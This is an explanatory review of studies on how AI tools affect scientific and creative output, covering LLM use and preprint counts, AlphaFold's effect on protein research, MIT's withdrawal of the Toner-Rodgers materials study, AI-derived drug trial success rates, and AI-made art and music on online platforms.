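Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, used difference-in-differences to study how many preprints scientists post. They collected 2.1 million preprints from three archives, dated January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word choice in the two versions. They counted a scientist as an adopter from the month of their first abstract that looked AI-assisted.

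After scientists adopted language models, their output rose by 36% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social science and law), relative to similar scientists who had not adopted them. The increases were largest, at up to 89%, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and smallest, at 24% to 46%, for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This is what one would expect if language models mainly save people the work of writing in a foreign language.

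More preprints do not necessarily mean more good science. Among papers without signs of AI, those written in more complex prose were more likely to be published in a journal or at a conference, but among AI-assisted papers, they were less likely to be.

#### A rise produced by the method

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, pointed out that dating a researcher's adoption of LLMs from their first flagged paper can make output appear to rise even if nothing has changed.

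Suppose a scientist posts an average of one paper a month, with the number varying at random, and a detector flags 30% of papers by chance. The month before the first flag, by definition, contains no flagged papers. Months with few papers are more likely to meet this condition, so the average for that month is 0.7 papers. Later months don't have to meet it, so they average 1. Output appears to rise by 43%, although the scientist is working as before.

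Renault and colleagues rebuilt the arXiv part of the study and found an average rise of about 43%. They then replaced the AI detector with a rule that flagged any abstract containing a common word unrelated to AI, such as "data", "paper" or "find", and the average rise was about 45%. Flagging at random gave about 35%. The original method gave about 12% when applied to 2020–2022, before ChatGPT existed. Their comment has since appeared in the journal *PNAS*, according to RITM, an economics research centre at Université Paris-Saclay.

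Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied that the artefact is real but explains only part of the rise. The artefact's size depends on how often the detector flags papers, so they compared their detector with random flagging at the same rate. The detector showed a rise 13% to 20% larger than random flagging did.

They also tried methods that avoid the problem. In one, they identified adopters from papers posted in 2023, then compared the adopters' output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17–25%, but this comparison has no control group, so other changes over those two years may have contributed. In another, the control group included scientists who would adopt later, whose output contains the same artefact, and the rise was about 7%. These two methods showed essentially no rise in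 data from before ChatGPT.

An association of 7% to 25% is still sizeable, but Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that language models caused it. Scientists may start using a chatbot because they have several papers to write. The lower end of that range is also consistent with the small, uncertain increase in Anthropic's randomised trial.

### AlphaFold's release as a natural experiment

The release of AlphaFold's predictions in July 2021 was close to a natural experiment, in which an event outside people's control divides them, or the things they study, into groups roughly at random. Researchers suddenly had free access to predicted shapes for hundreds of thousands of proteins, and few had expected the program to work so well.

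*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compared proteins instead of scientists. About 8% of the proteins in a large curated database already had a structure worked out by experiment, so AlphaFold's predictions added little for them but provided new information about the rest. If AlphaFold helped research, papers about proteins without an experimental structure should have increased relative to papers about those with one. This comparison doesn't depend on who chose to use AlphaFold, so scientists' ambition matters much less.

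Before AlphaFold, the proteins with known structures had 9 to 18 times as many papers as the others, depending on the counting method. Because of this gap, Hill and Stein assumed that without AlphaFold the two groups would have grown at the same rate, rather than by the same number of papers. The two groups had indeed followed similar trends in the years before the release.

After the release, research on proteins without known structures grew by 16% to 25% relative to research on proteins with known structures, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. These figures exclude papers that report structures. Papers about proteins with newly predicted structures were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it less likely that something unrelated caused the growth.

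The relative increase doesn't show how much research AlphaFold added. If each group of proteins would otherwise have had 100 papers, and scientists moved ten from the first group to the second, the totals would be 90 and 110, a relative increase of 22% with no additional papers. Hill and Stein found strong evidence that AlphaFold changed what biologists study, and weaker evidence that it made them discover more.

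#### Experiments after AlphaFold

Hill and Stein found that laboratories continued to work out structures by experiment at almost the same rate, but in a different way. In X-ray crystallography, researchers often need a similar structure as a starting point for interpreting their data. By the end of the period, among structures that used such a starting point but had no close experimental match, more than half began from an AlphaFold prediction. An early example was the membrane protein structure that Lupas's laboratory finished this way.

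*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) found that researchers whose work built on AlphaFold submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures than researchers with similar careers whose work did not. The Innovation Growth Lab study drew on 5 million papers, patents and other records.

The two results are hard to reconcile if AlphaFold caused the whole increase. A large rise among its many users should have noticeably raised the total, unless other researchers slowed down. A more plausible explanation is that productive structural biologists were more likely to cite AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say that they can't establish strict causal links and that citing the program is only a sign of exposure to it.

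They also compared AlphaFold with other recent advances in structural biology. Researchers who built on AlphaFold were more likely to have their work cited in patents, with increases of 23% to 34% across papers and researchers, but researchers who built on the other advances saw similar increases. New methods may generally attract patents, or inventors may follow the scientists who adopt new methods early. AlphaFold users published only 2.5% more papers.

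Google DeepMind (2025) cited the study as an "independent analysis" suggesting that AlphaFold users "see an increase of over 40%" in novel structures. That wording makes a difference between groups sound like an effect of using AlphaFold. According to Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in Science*, DeepMind supported the study, but the lab kept control of the study's methods.

AlphaFold also seems to be an exception to the narrowing that Hao and colleagues describe. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) tracked 245,396 experimental structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2 came out. AlphaFold provided information about proteins that little was known about, whereas many AI tools are useful only where there is already plenty of data.

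There is no sign yet that this has reached medicine. Hill and Stein looked at early laboratory tests of whether potential drugs bind to proteins, and found no significant shift towards proteins with newly predicted shapes. The data are noisy and end in 2024. A company also needs evidence that a protein matters in a disease before it looks for a drug, and a predicted shape doesn't provide that.

### The Toner-Rodgers paper

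In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper that seemed to solve most of these problems. It described an American company that had given more than 1,000 researchers an AI tool for designing materials. The company had supposedly chosen at random which teams got the tool first, so confounding would not be an issue.

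The paper also followed the results much further than most studies. It reported that researchers with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. The pattern was plausible, with the smallest gain at the stage furthest from the AI's own work.

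The paper became influential within months, although no journal had accepted it. *Nature* covered it, and Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that it was cited in Congress. Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, among those that cited it.

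Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists thanked in the paper, came to doubt it and told the university, which began a confidential review in early February 2025. The Congressional Research Service published its report in late March, when outsiders could not have known about the review.

On 16 May MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said that the author was no longer at the university. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT cited student privacy as its reason for not explaining what was wrong with the data. Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking publicly because the paper was already affecting discussions and projections about AI and science.

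Policymakers and economists badly wanted an estimate of AI's effect on invention, and almost nobody else claimed to have one from a randomised comparison inside a real company. Few readers could check the data because the paper did not name the company, and even a randomised comparison is uninformative if its data can't be trusted.

After MIT's statement, the paper can't be used as evidence that AI helps materials scientists or that it doesn't, so the question is where it was before November 2024. Estimates of AI's effect that people raised because of the paper should come back down, including those based on a forecast or report that used it.

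### Drugs in clinical trials

Drug trial outcomes are harder to inflate than preprint counts. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a drug is safe, Phase 2 whether it seems to work in patients, and Phase 3 whether it works in a much larger group. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted results up to the end of 2023 for drugs from companies that specialise in AI. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, had published success rates for the whole industry from 2011 to 2020.

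| Phase | Successful AI-derived drugs | Success rate | 95% confidence interval | Industry rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68% to 97% | 52% |
| 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% | 29% |

The difference in Phase 1 is too large to be luck. If it were real and the later phases stayed the same, the share of drugs that get from Phase 1 to approval would rise from about 8% to 13%, a major improvement for the industry.

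But the comparison may be unfair. The industry figure is the share of drugs that advance to the next phase, so a drug that completes Phase 1 safely but is dropped for lack of money counts as a failure. AI companies may also have chosen well-understood targets, for which chemists already knew how to make safe molecules.

Phase 2 is the more important test, because that is where most drugs turn out not to work. The sample is only ten drugs, so the true success rate could be anywhere from well below the industry's to more than twice as high. Rentosertib's small trial, published in 2025, was encouraging, but one more success would not narrow that range much.

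#### Which drugs to count

These rates also depend on what counts as an AI-derived drug. Jayatunga and colleagues included drugs for which AI had found the target, designed the molecule or suggested a new use for an existing medicine. AI's contribution differs greatly across these uses.

In early 2020, the company BenevolentAI used its software to suggest baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, for COVID-19. American regulators approved that use in 2022. AI had no part in making the molecule but may have led doctors to try it sooner.

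Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, is a borderline case of another kind. Nimbus designed it with Schrödinger's software, which relies heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning. In December 2025 Takeda, which owns the drug, announced that zasocitinib had succeeded in two Phase 3 trials. Whether this is a late-stage success for AI depends on whether the drug is classed as an AI drug or a product of computational chemistry.

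With so few drugs, such choices can greatly change the success rate. Adding one borderline success to the Phase 2 count and removing one borderline failure would raise the rate from 40% to 50%. Companies have a reason to choose this way, since an AI label is more attractive on a drug that worked.

Most drug companies now use machine learning somewhere in their research. If any such use makes a drug "AI-derived", nearly every new drug will soon qualify, leaving almost no other drugs for comparison. It would be more useful to record what AI did for each drug and compare, say, molecules that AI designed with molecules that chemists designed for the same target.

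### Pictures and songs online

Artists also choose whether to use AI, so studies of art platforms have the same confounding problem. Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, analysed more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of an online art platform. They compared artists before and after they adopted text-to-image programs, with other artists as a control group. Adopters posted 25% more works, and each view of their work was 50% more likely to earn a "favourite" from another user.

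An image program can make a picture in seconds, so a 25% increase in output is not surprising. The results for novelty are more relevant to breakthroughs. Adopters' subjects became less novel on average, although their most novel subjects became more novel. Their visual style became less novel both on average and in their most novel work.

The rise in the most novel subjects looks promising because breakthroughs are exceptional works, but some of it may come from artists posting more pictures. If novelty follows a bell curve, the most novel of five pictures will on average be about 0.13 standard deviations more novel than the most novel of four, even if the artist's ideas are no better. The 25% figure may also be biased. If researchers date adoption from the first picture an artist labels as AI-made, busy months are more likely to count as the start, much as in the studies of preprints.

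In music, AI has had a much larger effect on what people upload than on what they hear. The streaming service Deezer, which uses software to detect fully AI-generated songs, said in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 of them a day, or 34% of new uploads. They accounted for about 0.5% of streams. Deezer judged that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent, with people using bots to play songs and collect the royalties. If so, as little as 0.15% of all streams came from people listening to these songs. In January 2026 Deezer said it was receiving more than 60,000 of them a day.

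Comparing 34% with 0.5% exaggerates how unpopular AI music is, because the 34% covers only new songs while the 0.5% covers everything on the service. Most listening goes to older songs, and most new songs by people also attract few listeners. A fairer comparison would count how often real people played AI and human songs a year after they were uploaded on the same day. It would still miss songs like Xania Monet's if the detector did not classify recordings with human lyrics as fully AI-generated.
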